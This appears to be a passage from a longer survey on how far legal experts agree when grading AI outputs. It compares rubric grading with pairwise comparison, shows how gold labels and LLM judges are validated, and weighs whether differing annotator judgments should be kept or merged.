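Other evaluations remove disputed questions. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included a research question only if its answer was objective enough for attorneys to agree on. Its 413 questions average 9.4 yes-or-no criteria each. When three attorneys graded 341 criteria, pairs of them agreed on 83.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.644. That rate implies that the three split two to one on about a quarter of the criteria, even after the researchers had selected for agreement. The researchers acknowledge that their selection leaves out strategy, client counseling, negotiation, and drafting choices with no single correct answer.

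### Fifty-one lawyers and two ways to grade

Comparative judgment requires less of experts because they only have to choose the better of two outputs. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it against rubrics with 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the rest. The 30 tasks, taken from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, included revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor and drafting questions for a first interview with a defendant.

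The researchers needed outputs whose quality ranking they knew independently of either method. They instructed a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write each piece of work at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level. Each level covered six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience thought the resulting differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The researchers kept the levels fairly close because obvious differences would have made the comparisons too easy.

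The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. For a rubric task, a lawyer scored one output from each level against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. Rubrics had two to 26 criteria, and some deducted points for errors or irrelevant material. For a comparison task, the lawyer judged all three pairs of outputs and could not declare a tie. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

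| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling | 82 of 90 | 51 of 90 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation uses all the lawyers' judgments on a task. It is 1 if the three levels come out in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighboring levels have swapped places, and −1 if the order is reversed. For rubrics, the researchers ranked the levels by average score. For comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each level a strength, here a or b, so that

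probability of choosing A over B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

and picks the strengths that best fit the lawyers' choices.

When the researchers used the rubrics to compare outputs from different quality levels, about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons were ties. Where an excellent and an intermediate output did differ on a criterion, the excellent one got more points only 57 percent of the time. Most of the criteria in a sample of five rubrics concerned completeness. Lawyers may agree perfectly on a criterion such as "identifies the notice period" without learning which draft is better, because two drafts can both meet it even if only one explains the consequences of missing the notice period.

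### How pooling finds an order that individuals miss

Individual lawyers were much less reliable than the 0.908 suggests. They chose the lower-level output in a third of comparisons. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers only 66.2 percent of the time, and two judgments comparing the same levels on the same task agreed only 55.3 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences between texts, because the researchers had generated 50 versions per level and the lawyers generally saw different ones.

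Pooling judgments helps because individual errors partly cancel out. If each lawyer has a 66.9 percent chance of choosing the higher level and errs independently, a majority of three lawyers will be right 74 percent of the time. With 17 judgments, the average for each pair of levels, the majority will be right 93 percent of the time, which is close to the 91 percent of pairs (82 of 90) that came out in the intended order.

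With the rubrics' 54.2 percent, the same calculation gives only 64 percent for 17 lawyers. Pooling therefore turns a gap of about 13 percentage points between individual judgments into a much larger gap between rankings. An evaluator who can afford only one or two lawyers should give more weight to the individual figures than to the rank correlations.

Adding more lawyers doesn't correct an error they all make. If a rubric ignores the quality that distinguishes two drafts, collecting more scores makes the average more precise but still doesn't measure that quality. Side-by-side comparisons have the same weakness if most lawyers share a habit, such as preferring longer answers.

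### The effect of length

The lawyers may well have tended to favor longer outputs. The higher-level output was the longer one in 99.3 percent of the original comparisons, so a person who always picked the longer text would have scored higher than every lawyer in the study. Excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to return for another 300 comparisons. Each comparison reused an excellent output that the lawyer had already judged against a shorter, lower-level one. This time, the lower-level output was a new one that was longer than the excellent output by about the same amount. The lawyers chose the excellent output 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent.

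To estimate how much length contributed, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output as much as being shorter now hurt it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

so L is 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66 percent of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 44 to 94 percent.

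Preferring longer memos isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one misses. The new outputs may also have differed from the old ones in more than length. But if length had no effect on their choices, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent output only 57 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 17 lawyers would be right about 72 percent of the time instead of 93. Comparisons might still beat rubrics, but by much less than the main result suggests.

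Another reason for caution is that lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favored the higher level in only 55.7 percent of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3 percent. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. It may also mean that the model's standard for excellent work differs from an experienced lawyer's.

Nagl also objects that the six qualities rose and fell together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Yang and colleagues tested answers with mixed qualities, such as strong analysis with weak precision. Comparisons kept their advantage, but a language model did the grading. Their rubrics may have been a poor match for the qualities being varied, so other rubrics might do better.

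The study also does not establish that lawyers agree more when they compare outputs than when they score them. In 206 cases, multiple lawyers scored the same output by rubric, and their agreement was moderate (0.442). But multiple lawyers compared the same pair of outputs in only three cases, far too few for a useful measure of agreement.

### What a rubric leaves out and a comparison hides

A rubric can produce agreement by leaving out what experts dispute. Suppose lawyers disagree about whether a settlement letter is too aggressive. If the rubric asks only whether the letter states the claim, the deadline and the amount, they will probably agree on every criterion. Reducing a five-point scale to yes or no can have a similar effect because, as Nagl points out, coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information.

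Rubrics can also penalize a sound answer that takes an unexpected route. Nagl gives the example of an exam with four points for question A and six for question B, which arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who makes a good case for "no" never reaches B. Marking that candidate out of ten penalizes a defensible view of the law, but marking them out of four lets a much shorter answer earn full marks. Someone has to decide how to compare the two routes before grading starts.

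A side-by-side comparison lets lawyers consider qualities that nobody listed, but it doesn't record why they chose as they did. Two lawyers may prefer the same indemnification clause, one because it protects the client better and the other because the opposing side is more likely to accept it. Their votes count as agreement, although they would disagree about a third draft that was more protective but less likely to be accepted. A split vote is just as hard to interpret. The lawyers in JudgmentBench had to choose even when a decision felt like a coin toss, so an even split could mean that they disagreed strongly or saw no difference.

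The winner of a side-by-side comparison may be wrong. If two memos both cite a repealed statute, one of them still wins. A lawyer who needs to know whether a memo is safe to send has to check it against a standard rather than another memo.

### Choosing a format

Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria suit content that an answer must have, such as the controlling statute or a filing deadline. They also suit cases where someone needs reasons, such as a student contesting a grade or a developer fixing a model. Evaluators should report which questions and criteria they dropped because experts could not agree. Otherwise, readers may take high agreement on the rest as evidence that lawyers agree about the whole task.

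Side-by-side comparisons are quicker than rubrics for ranking models on complete pieces of work, and they may pick up differences that a rubric misses. They need enough lawyers for pooling their judgments to work, and outputs of similar length or at least some pairs in which the weaker output is longer. At the median times in JudgmentBench, however, comparing every pair takes longer than scoring each output by rubric when there are six or more outputs, so a larger study should have each lawyer judge only a sample of the pairs.

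An evaluator who wants to learn how lawyers understand an abstract criterion should ask for their own views and collect as many answers as the budget allows. This can be useful before writing a prescriptive rule. If ten lawyers split evenly over whether a definition is a norm, the rule's author knows that half the profession may object to the rule.

An evaluator who needs both a ranking and reasons could have lawyers choose between two outputs, mark the rubric criteria that decided the choice, and add any reason the rubric lacks. Yang and colleagues suggest combining rubrics with side-by-side comparisons, but according to Nagl, nobody has yet tested comparisons that require a reason for each criterion. A small pilot would be cheap. If several lawyers added the same reason, the evaluator would know what was missing from the rubric.

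## What limited expert agreement does to ground truth and to tests of automated judges

None of the legal data sets in Braun's survey kept the rejected labels when experts disagreed. An evaluator can score models only against the final labels, so the way researchers settle disagreements can raise or lower every score.

### Four ways to get one answer

With yes-or-no labels, two annotators and an independent arbiter produce the same result as a majority vote of three people, because the third vote matters only when the first two differ. Having an arbiter label only the disputed items therefore saves a lot of work. But an arbiter who knows that an item is disputed may treat the dispute as a reason for doubt, so the result may differ from a majority vote.

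Under forced agreement, annotators discuss each disputed item until they settle on one label. Discussion can expose a misreading, but a junior lawyer may also defer to a senior one, and agreement afterwards is 100 percent in either case. A majority vote avoids the pressure to defer.

Filtering removes the disputed items. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it in *LEGALREWARDBENCH* to build a test of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. The test contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each task. Fixed rules scored the answers to a few tasks, such as predicting a prison sentence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the rest. The researchers paired answers with clearly different scores, asked a law student which answer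 in each pair was better, and kept a pair only if the student preferred the higher-scoring answer.

Filtering works well if the student and the automatic scorer make unrelated mistakes. If each is right 80 percent of the time, they agree on 68 percent of pairs, and the shared preference is right in 94 percent of those. But the discarded third would contain most of the hard pairs. Huang and colleagues don't report how many pairs they discarded. Filtering also can't remove mistakes the student and scorer share, such as a preference for a polished answer that relies on outdated law.

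In a double-blind check of 5 percent of the pairs, two people gave the same verdict 79 percent of the time, and people matched the automatic preference 80 percent of the time. Excluding ties, these figures were 84 and 86 percent. If the checked pairs came from the final set, another law student would not confirm about a fifth of the gold labels.

Oddly, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, did better on legal analysis, where people agreed with one another less, than on legal writing. On analysis, people agreed only 65 percent of the time, but the model matched the gold label on 87 percent of pairs. On writing, people agreed 96 percent of the time and the model scored 83 percent. The annotators had seen the automatic scorer's reasons for the writing tasks, which probably brought their answers closer together. On analysis, the filter may have kept the pairs whose gold label another language model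 could easily predict. The samples for each type of task are small, so chance may also have played a part.

The filtered labels still seem useful for ranking models, even if lawyers would dispute many of them individually. Huang and colleagues had ten reward models each choose the best of four answers to questions from two other Chinese legal benchmarks. Ranking the reward models by the quality of their choices gave almost the same order as LegalRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

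### What a perfect model would score

Disagreement between experts also limits what a score can show. Suppose every item has one true answer, there are two possible labels, and each of two experts is right with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If the experts do better than chance, this gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

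The two French experts who looked for unnamed articles of the Civil Code agreed on 66.6 percent of passages, so a, the probability that an expert gives the true answer, is about 0.79. A model that always gave the true answer would match one of these experts about 79 percent of the time. It would match a majority vote of three such experts with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), or about 88 percent of the time.

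These figures depend on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Each item has one true answer | No model can be perfect, because experts may hold different defensible readings |
| There are only two labels | Two mistaken experts can also disagree with each other, so the formula no longer applies |
| Both experts are equally accurate | One may be right every time and the other 66.6 percent of the time, so a perfect model would score 100 percent against the first and 67 percent against the second |
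| All items are equally hard | If the experts are certain about some items and guess on the rest, a perfect model would score only 67 percent against either |
| The experts' mistakes are unrelated | Shared mistakes raise agreement, so a perfect model could score below 79 percent |

The French experts don't fit the simple model, because Annotator 2 said "yes" much more often than Annotator 1. If Annotator 1 consistently applies a strict standard and Annotator 2 a lenient one, a model that follows either standard perfectly would score 100 percent against that annotator and only 67 percent against the other, so the 79 percent figure would describe neither comparison.

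The 79 percent figure is the score that a perfect model would be expected to get if the assumptions hold. Researchers often call such a figure a ceiling, but a model can score higher by copying an expert's habits. For example, if one expert tends to say "yes" whenever a passage repeats the wording of an article, a model that copies this habit could score higher against that expert than a model that always gave the legally correct answer.

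### How the French gold labels came about

The French study was meant to help lawyers find cases that a keyword search misses. For example, Article 2274 of the Civil Code presumes good faith. A court applies the article when it writes that a growing rent debt is not enough to prove bad faith, but a search for "article 2274" won't find that sentence.

Floro and colleagues collected 182,155 decisions from French courts of first instance. A search model proposed 40,566 pairs of a passage and an article, and OpenAI's o3, instructed to answer "no" when in doubt, accepted 4,206 of them. A legally trained team member selected 1,015 of those, covering 418 articles. Because o3 had accepted every pair, the data set consists of cases that look like applications of the article, which makes it harder than a random sample of passages.

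A third expert settled the 339 disputes between the two annotators, answering "no" in 314 and "yes" in 25. In 147 disputes (43.4 percent), the third expert decided that the passage only stated facts or a party's claims, without reasoning by the court. In one disputed passage, a party denied having given up the right to rely on a time limit and recited the legal test for giving it up. One expert recognized the test from article 2251, but the other two pointed out that the court was only reporting the party's argument.

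In another 61 disputes, the third expert found that a special set of rules applied instead of the article. In one of them, a court had written that a copy of a credit agreement was only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361, so one expert judged that the court had applied the article. Another objected that consumer credit has its own rules of proof, and the third expert agreed.

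Floro and colleagues report that the third expert sided with Annotator 1, the stricter of the two, in 73.5 percent of disputes. We can work out where this happened from their other counts.

| Dispute | Third expert: yes | Third expert: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 no, Annotator 2 yes | 16 | 240 | 256 |
| Annotator 1 yes, Annotator 2 no | 9 | 74 | 83 |

The third expert said "no" in 94 percent of the disputes where Annotator 1 had said "no", and in 89 percent of those where Annotator 1 had said "yes". So the third expert rejected almost everything in dispute rather than generally following Annotator 1's reading.

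The gold labels may therefore mix two standards. The 425 passages that both annotators marked "yes" kept that label without a third opinion, although an expert this strict might have rejected some of them too.

### Whether models fail where experts disagree

Floro and colleagues then trained models to predict the gold labels. The best was an ensemble, which combined the outputs of four language models. It had an accuracy of 77 percent and an F1 score of 0.70. (F1 here combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that were correct, 81 percent, with the share of gold "yes" items that it found, 62 percent.)

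The ensemble produced 66 false positives, answering "yes" where the gold label was "no". About two thirds of these (45) were on the third of items that the experts disputed. Floro and colleagues conclude from this that models fail where experts disagree.

That comparison exaggerates the effect. False positives can occur only on items with a gold label of "no", and 314 of those 565 items (56 percent) are disputed. If disagreement made no difference, about 56 percent of the false positives would still fall on disputed items, compared with the actual share of 68 percent.

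An odds ratio makes a fairer comparison because it uses only the items labeled "no". Among these, the ensemble got 45 disputed items wrong and 269 right, and 21 agreed items wrong and 230 right. The odds ratio is (45/269) / (21/230), or 1.83, so the odds of a false positive were 83 percent higher on disputed items.

The effect also appears outside the ensemble. The odds ratios for nine simpler classifiers ranged from 1.28 to 2.91, and seven remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Two models of a different design had odds ratios of about 2.2. Differences in text length or shared vocabulary did not explain the results.

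But the pattern reverses when false negatives are included.

| Ensemble's errors | Items the experts agreed on | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, among gold "no" | 21 of 251 (8.4%) | 45 of 314 (14.3%) |
| False negatives, among gold "yes" | 161 of 425 (37.9%) | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| All errors | 182 of 676 (26.9%) | 56 of 339 (16.5%) |

The ensemble's false positive and false negative rates were both higher on disputed items, but its overall error rate was lower. This happened because it was much better at recognizing a "no" than a "yes", and the third expert labeled nearly all the disputed items "no". Always answering "no" would have been even more accurate on those items, with an error rate of 7.4 percent. The difference in false negative rates could easily be due to chance, since only 25 disputed items had a gold label of "yes".

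Floro and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident on disputed items. When the ensemble put the probability of a "yes" between 80 and 90 percent, the gold label was "yes" for 98 percent of the agreed items and 38 percent of the disputed ones. Part of this gap comes from the labeling, because a strict arbiter labeled nearly all the disputed items "no" and the ensemble had no information about which items were disputed.

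On each of the 45 disputed false positives, one of the two original experts had also said "yes", so a more lenient arbiter would have turned some of these errors into correct answers. Annotator 1 matched 91 percent of the gold labels, but Annotator 2 matched only 75 percent. The ensemble was slightly more accurate than Annotator 2, a trained expert who had helped to create the labels. By F1, however, Annotator 2 did better than the ensemble, with 0.78 against 0.70.

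The study gives good evidence that models accept more of the rejected passages when experts disagreed about them. It can't show whether those passages are legally ambiguous or whether the third expert was unusually strict. To test this, a second arbiter could relabel the disputed passages, or the third expert could label a sample of disputed and agreed passages without knowing which were which.

### Testing a judge against one expert

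An LLM judge has to match experts whose own labels are uncertain. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* examines whether language models can assess rationales for violations found by the European Court of Human Rights, and it shows how little a test with only one expert can establish.

The study used ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. One expert and two automatic techniques each selected passages from every case, which produced 30 sets. A second expert then judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. One technique failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the other failed both in seven. Many of its "reasons" were fragments such as "stated that, based".

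Three language models judged the same 30 sets. Llama 3.1 had the highest kappa for sufficiency, 0.40, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The highest kappa for support was 0.29, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.60. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better, but a better model wouldn't narrow these wide intervals. The 30 sets also come from only ten cases, so they contain less independent information than sets from 30 separate cases would.

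Even a precise kappa of 0.40 would be hard to interpret because nobody else judged the 30 sets. The model is doing as well as a lawyer if two human rights lawyers would also reach only 0.40, but badly if they would reach 0.80. During training, the researchers' experts had judged individual passages from five other cases, with an alpha of 0.73 for one technique and 0.53 for the other, but that was a different task, and they rejected more than 90 percent of the passages.

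LLM judges can agree closely with each other but not with an expert. After the researchers gave Gemma and Mixtral examples of the expert's judgments in polished wording, the two models agreed with each other on sufficiency at a kappa of 0.87, but their kappas with the expert were only 0.21 and 0.19. An evaluator who had only the models' answers could have mistaken their agreement for accuracy.

The same study found a more basic problem in earlier data sets that took their labels from the Court. A 2019 data set labelled 5,263 cases "no violation", but the Court had reached that conclusion in only 1,143 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the Court never decided whether there had been a violation. In some, the Court had found a violation, but its conclusion lacked the keywords the data set's makers had searched for. A 2021 data set was much better, with 1,005 correct labels out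 of 1,045. What a court held may have one correct answer, but researchers still have to extract it correctly. Researchers can fix these errors by reading the judgment, but they can't settle a dispute between experts that way.

### Giving the judge smaller decisions

Two Chinese benchmarks from 2026, PLawBench and LexRubric, use rubrics to make an automated judge's task more manageable. PLawBench covers client consultations, case analysis and legal drafting. According to *LexRubric*, PLawBench's criteria can combine several requirements. One criterion might require an answer to cite the right provision, state its conditions and apply them to the facts. If an answer meets only two of these requirements, an expert may pass it while an automated judge fails it, even though they agree about what the answer contains.

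LexRubric splits such requirements into separate yes-or-no criteria, 12,337 of them for 649 questions. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults such as misleading advice. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, decides only whether an answer meets each criterion. A program adds up the points and divides the sum by the highest possible total.

Smaller decisions remove confusion about partial answers, but they don't make the rubric correct. For LexRubric, several experts wrote rubrics for each question, which were merged in a manual review. The team then had three Qwen3 models of different sizes answer the questions and flagged any question where the scores did not rank the models in the expected order. The team repaired faulty rubrics with AI assistance, experts confirmed the changes, and questions that still separated the models poorly were removed.

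The experts had annotated 872 questions, at a cost of about $154,000, and the final set of 649 leaves out at least a quarter of them. When a small model scores as well as a large one on a question, the rubric may be bad, or the large model may give worse legal advice. A filter that expects larger models to do better could remove or alter questions of the second kind.

### An LLM judge as a fifth expert

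*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a study of military planning, used enough experts to compare an automated judge with each of them. Before staff officers propose a plan, they carry out a mission analysis, which sets out the tasks, limits, risks and missing information. As with much legal advice, two such analyses can differ and both be sound.

Language models wrote analyses of ten fictional crises, and experts created 1,257 pass-or-fail criteria for grading them. To test the judge, GPT-5.6, four trained planners graded ten of the analyses on 19 criteria each, or 190 items. The planners had the same information as the judge, which did not include the documents behind the analyses. The test can therefore show how people and models apply a rubric, but not whether a high score means a good military analysis.

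The planners' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, and they split two against two on 26 items. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared the judge with the planners in several ways.

| Comparison | Judge | Planners |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with the majority of four, without tied items | 0.54 | No equivalent figure |
| Average kappa with individual planners | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Average kappa with the majority of the other three planners | 0.46 | 0.52 |
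| Fleiss' kappa of the panel, with and without the judge | 0.41 | 0.42 |

One of the researchers' two conditions for using a judge was that its kappa with the majority be at least as high as the planners' average kappa with one another. GPT-5.6 passed easily, with 0.54 against 0.43, but this comparison favors the judge because a majority is more reliable than an individual and because removing ties leaves the easier items.

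The simple model from the French data shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose four experts and a judge are each right 79 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. The judge will agree with any one expert on 67 percent of items and with the majority of the four on 77 percent of the items that aren't tied, a gain of ten percentage points even though the judge is no more accurate than the experts.

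The comparison with the other three planners is fairer because it measures the judge and the left-out planner against the same majority. The judge scored 0.46, slightly below the planners' average of 0.52 but within their range of 0.42 to 0.62.

Adding the judge as a fifth grader is a less sensitive test because six of the panel's ten pairs consist only of planners, and the judge doesn't affect their agreement. If the judge's average kappa with the planners had been 0.30 instead of 0.40, the panel's kappa would have fallen only to about 0.37.

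The planners and the automated judge also disagreed about serious mistakes, which the averages don't show. Some criteria describe a critical error, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. On the 22 such items where the planners reached a majority, they found the error in two and the judge found it in ten. Confusing wording may explain part of this gap, since a "pass" on these criteria meant that the mistake was present. The researchers later corrected thirteen of the criteria that penalize mistakes. A lawyer would still want to know about a similar gap before trusting an automated judge to detect invented cases or repealed statutes.

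The researchers also chose the judge and its prompt partly based on results from these 190 items, so agreement may be somewhat lower on new ones. However, they confirmed that the stricter of two prompts did better on a prespecified half of the items.

### When a judge can replace an expert

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators who have labeled the same items, but no gold label. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model's labels or that annotator's are closer to the other annotators' labels.

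Suppose three lawyers and an automated judge each label 100 sentences, and the test leaves out one of the lawyers, Anna. For each sentence, the test compares how well Anna and the automated judge match the other two lawyers. Whichever matches better gets a point, and both get a point if they tie.

Say Anna and the judge choose the same label for 80 sentences. On the other 20, the two remaining lawyers side with Anna ten times, side with the judge four times, and split six times. The judge gets 80 + 6 + 4 = 90 points, and Anna gets 80 + 6 + 10 = 96.

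Anna did better, but the test can still count this as a win for the judge because it makes an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge wins against an annotator if

judge's share of points > annotator's share of points − ε

and a statistical test shows that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Expert labels cost the most, so they get the largest allowance. In the example, the judge's 0.90 is well above 0.96 − 0.20, so it wins against Anna. The test then repeats the comparison for the other two lawyers, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

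Passing therefore means the judge is close enough to the experts to justify the savings, which is a weaker claim than saying it is as good as an expert. In law, an allowance of 20 percentage points may be too generous if evaluators use the labels to decide whether a product gives safe advice. They can set ε to 0.05 or 0, but will then need more items to show that the judge wins.

A judge can also pass without finding any defects. Suppose each of the three lawyers finds a required component missing in five of 100 legal propositions. A judge that always answers "present" differs from each lawyer on only five items, so its score can be at most five percentage points below any lawyer's. With an ε of 0.2, it wins against all three.

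The result also depends on the panel. If two of the three lawyers are lenient, a lenient automated judge will resemble the majority and win against the strict lawyer, even if a court would later agree with that lawyer. The test can't be run with two experts, as in LP-Eval, or with one, as in the study of human rights rationales.

Whether a judge is "as good as an expert" depends on what it is used for. A developer who only wants to rank models can accept some wrong verdicts if they affect all the models about equally. In MA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 had a kappa of only 0.34 with the planners' majority, but it ranked ten models in nearly the same order as GPT-5.6 did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The similar rankings are encouraging, but the two judges might share a bias, and the planners graded too few analyses to produce a ranking of their own.

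A law firm that uses an automated judge to check individual memos needs reliable verdicts on each one, especially on rare and serious errors. It could have a lawyer insert errors, such as a citation to a repealed statute or a wrong deadline, into sound memos and count how many the judge finds. It should also count how often the judge reports errors in the original memos. The evaluator knows where the inserted errors are, so this test doesn't depend on experts agreeing about them. The test can't replace expert judgment on abstract criteria, where lawyers may disagree about whether a change is an error.

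## Should differing expert judgments be kept or merged?

In the French study, a third expert settled every dispute, nearly always with a "no". The project could instead have kept both answers for each disputed passage. Some researchers would merge such labels because a decision needs one answer. Others would keep them separate because disagreement contains useful information about the texts and the law. Xu, Santosh and Plank go furthest, arguing that legitimate differences between people's judgments should be preserved for their own sake.

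### One answer for one decision

A company that compares two versions of a legal assistant will usually release only one. In *HERO*, a method for evaluating generative models, Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that a difference of a few percentage points can decide which model goes to hundreds of millions of users. They define the target of an evaluation as the gold label, which comes from one expert or a consensus of experts inside the organization. They call labels from crowd workers, outside vendors or LLM judges "silver" and treat them only as estimates of the gold label.

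HERO merges labels by giving more weight to answers from more reliable labelers. It uses earlier evaluation rounds, in which experts labeled some of the items, to estimate how often each labeler answers "yes" when the gold label is "yes" (sensitivity) and "no" when it is "no" (specificity). A majority vote would count all labelers equally, even though the agreement rates of seven silver labelers in one of the data sets ranged from below 0.4 to above 0.8.

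Suppose one reviewer is right 95 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time. The first calls a contract clause defective and the other two call it sound. If half of all clauses are defective and the reviewers err independently, the odds that the gold label is "defective" are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.40 / 0.60) = 8.4 to 1

even though the majority says the opposite. The same weighting helps when different people grade different models. If a strict lawyer graded most of the new model's answers and a lenient one most of the old model's, the new model would look worse than it is.

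But HERO takes the gold label as given, so it can bring everyone's labels closer to a chosen standard but can't show that the standard is right. If we treat the third French expert's decisions as gold, Annotator 2 has a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of only 58 percent, so HERO would discount that annotator's "yes". (The sensitivity is high partly because passages that both annotators accepted never reached the third expert.) If we treat Annotator 2's labels as gold instead, Annotator 1 becomes the unreliable one, missing 38 percent of the "yes" passages.

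In a law firm, one expert's judgment may be enough. If one partner is responsible for the firm's advice, the product has to meet that partner's standard, and a colleague's different reading is a reason to talk to the partner rather than to change the score. The makers of a public benchmark don't have that authority over other lawyers.

### Keeping disagreement because it is useful

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, notes that majority voting causes problems when the true experts may be outnumbered or when a text has several valid readings. One of the French disputes depended on the special rules of proof for consumer credit. On a panel of two generalists and one credit specialist, the generalists could easily outvote the specialist.

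Disagreement can also help to train models. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which models trained on individual annotators' labels matched or beat models trained on merged labels, and gave more informative uncertainty estimates. Those experiments concerned hate speech and emotion, but another experiment improved a model's grammatical tagging by training it to also predict the distribution of annotators' answers. Grammar depends little on personal values, so the benefit isn't limited to questions of opinion. It may be smaller in law, where texts are long and a data set often has two annotators instead of dozens.

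How useful disagreement is depends on its cause. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (Zaghouani, 2026) looks back on twenty years of building language resources. When annotators disagreed about syntax, the instructions were usually unclear or someone had made a mistake, and better guidelines and adjudication worked reasonably well. The same methods worked badly for hate speech because Arabic speakers from different countries genuinely disagreed about what was offensive, and the researchers wanted to understand that disagreement.

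Zaghouani describes another project, in which annotators judged which claims deserve fact-checking. They understood the task differently. Some chose important claims, others chose claims that someone could verify, and others chose claims that people were likely to believe. Many legal labels are similar. Lawyers who judge whether a simplified clause keeps its legal meaning may compare its wording, the result a court would reach, or what a customer would understand. Merging their labels would average answers to three different questions. Once the evaluator notices this, asking the questions separately is better than merging the labels or preserving the confusion.

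### A legal project without an arbiter

Zanoli and colleagues kept annotators' disagreements in their project on Italian court judgments. They declined to have a senior annotator resolve discrepancies because variation may come from ambiguity, real disagreement or several correct answers. Instead, nine lawyers met three times to negotiate the instructions, then labeled 50 judgments on unfair competition, with two or three lawyers annotating each.

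The researchers measured agreement with gamma, a coefficient based on both where a marked passage lies and which label it has. Gamma is 1 for perfect agreement and below 0 for agreement worse than random. It averaged 0.64 for the main sections of a judgment and 0.48 for the smaller parts within them, but varied widely between judgments.

Lawyers disagreed about how to label a judge's summary of the facts that also reported the parties' claims. One marked the claims separately, and another labeled the whole passage as background. The project was meant to help judges search earlier cases, which doesn't require a single label because a search index can store a passage under both headings.

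Other disagreements are less obviously worth keeping. Zanoli and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions remained ambiguous about decisions announced in the middle of the reasoning. Several annotators also complained about the software, which may have severely affected the quality of their work. Even without an arbiter, a project can correct labels that the software garbled.

Some of the merging also happened earlier, in the meetings, because the lawyers settled on common rules before comparing many of their labels. Zanoli and colleagues cite an experiment outside law in which pairs of annotators wrote guidelines together. Agreement rose within each pair but was much lower between people from different pairs. Nine lawyers who negotiate their own rules may similarly create a standard that another lawyer would not share.

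### Disagreement as an end in itself

For Xu, Santosh and Plank, human label variation is more than a signal that can improve models. They call it a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. The argument mainly concerns preference data, in which people say which of two model answers is better. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Much disagreement is not error. In two preference data sets, annotators disagreed on over 30 percent of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.
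2. The remaining disagreement reflects what people value. Asked whether a language model would need a body to be sentient, one model answer said no and another called the question open. Annotators differed over which they preferred.
3. Developers train models on these preferences, and the models go on to influence people's decisions and political beliefs.
4. Major public preference data sets have only one annotator per example or merge several labels into one. Training on merged labels rewards a model equally for a decisive answer whether people agreed or were divided.
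5. Merging therefore removes some people's values from systems that affect everyone. Developers should make preserving variation a basic design goal, even at extra cost.

The first four steps give a good reason to stop discarding labels by default. The last step is harder to accept as stated. If merging is wrong because it leaves out people the system affects, then variation matters for their sake rather than in itself. Xu, Santosh and Plank call variation both an "intrinsic value" and a "design principle", but a design principle can rest on other values, such as fairness. They also exclude errors and ask developers to choose annotators carefully, which would be odd if any spread of labels had value in itself.

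A more modest version of the claim survives this criticism, namely that developers should be able to keep differing judgments without first showing that this improves a model's score. Munir and colleagues reach a similar position in their review of annotation research, where they call for "perspectivist adjudication" and for redefining expertise to include lived experience.

Xu, Santosh and Plank accept that some settings need a single decision, and they take courts that publish dissents as their model. An AI system could likewise give one answer and preserve the competing views in its reasoning, with an explanation of why one prevailed. For the asylum sentence, the record might look like this:

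| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer used for the score | Rule |
| Reason | Courts often state duties in the present tense |
| Dissent | Fact, because the sentence describes what authorities do |
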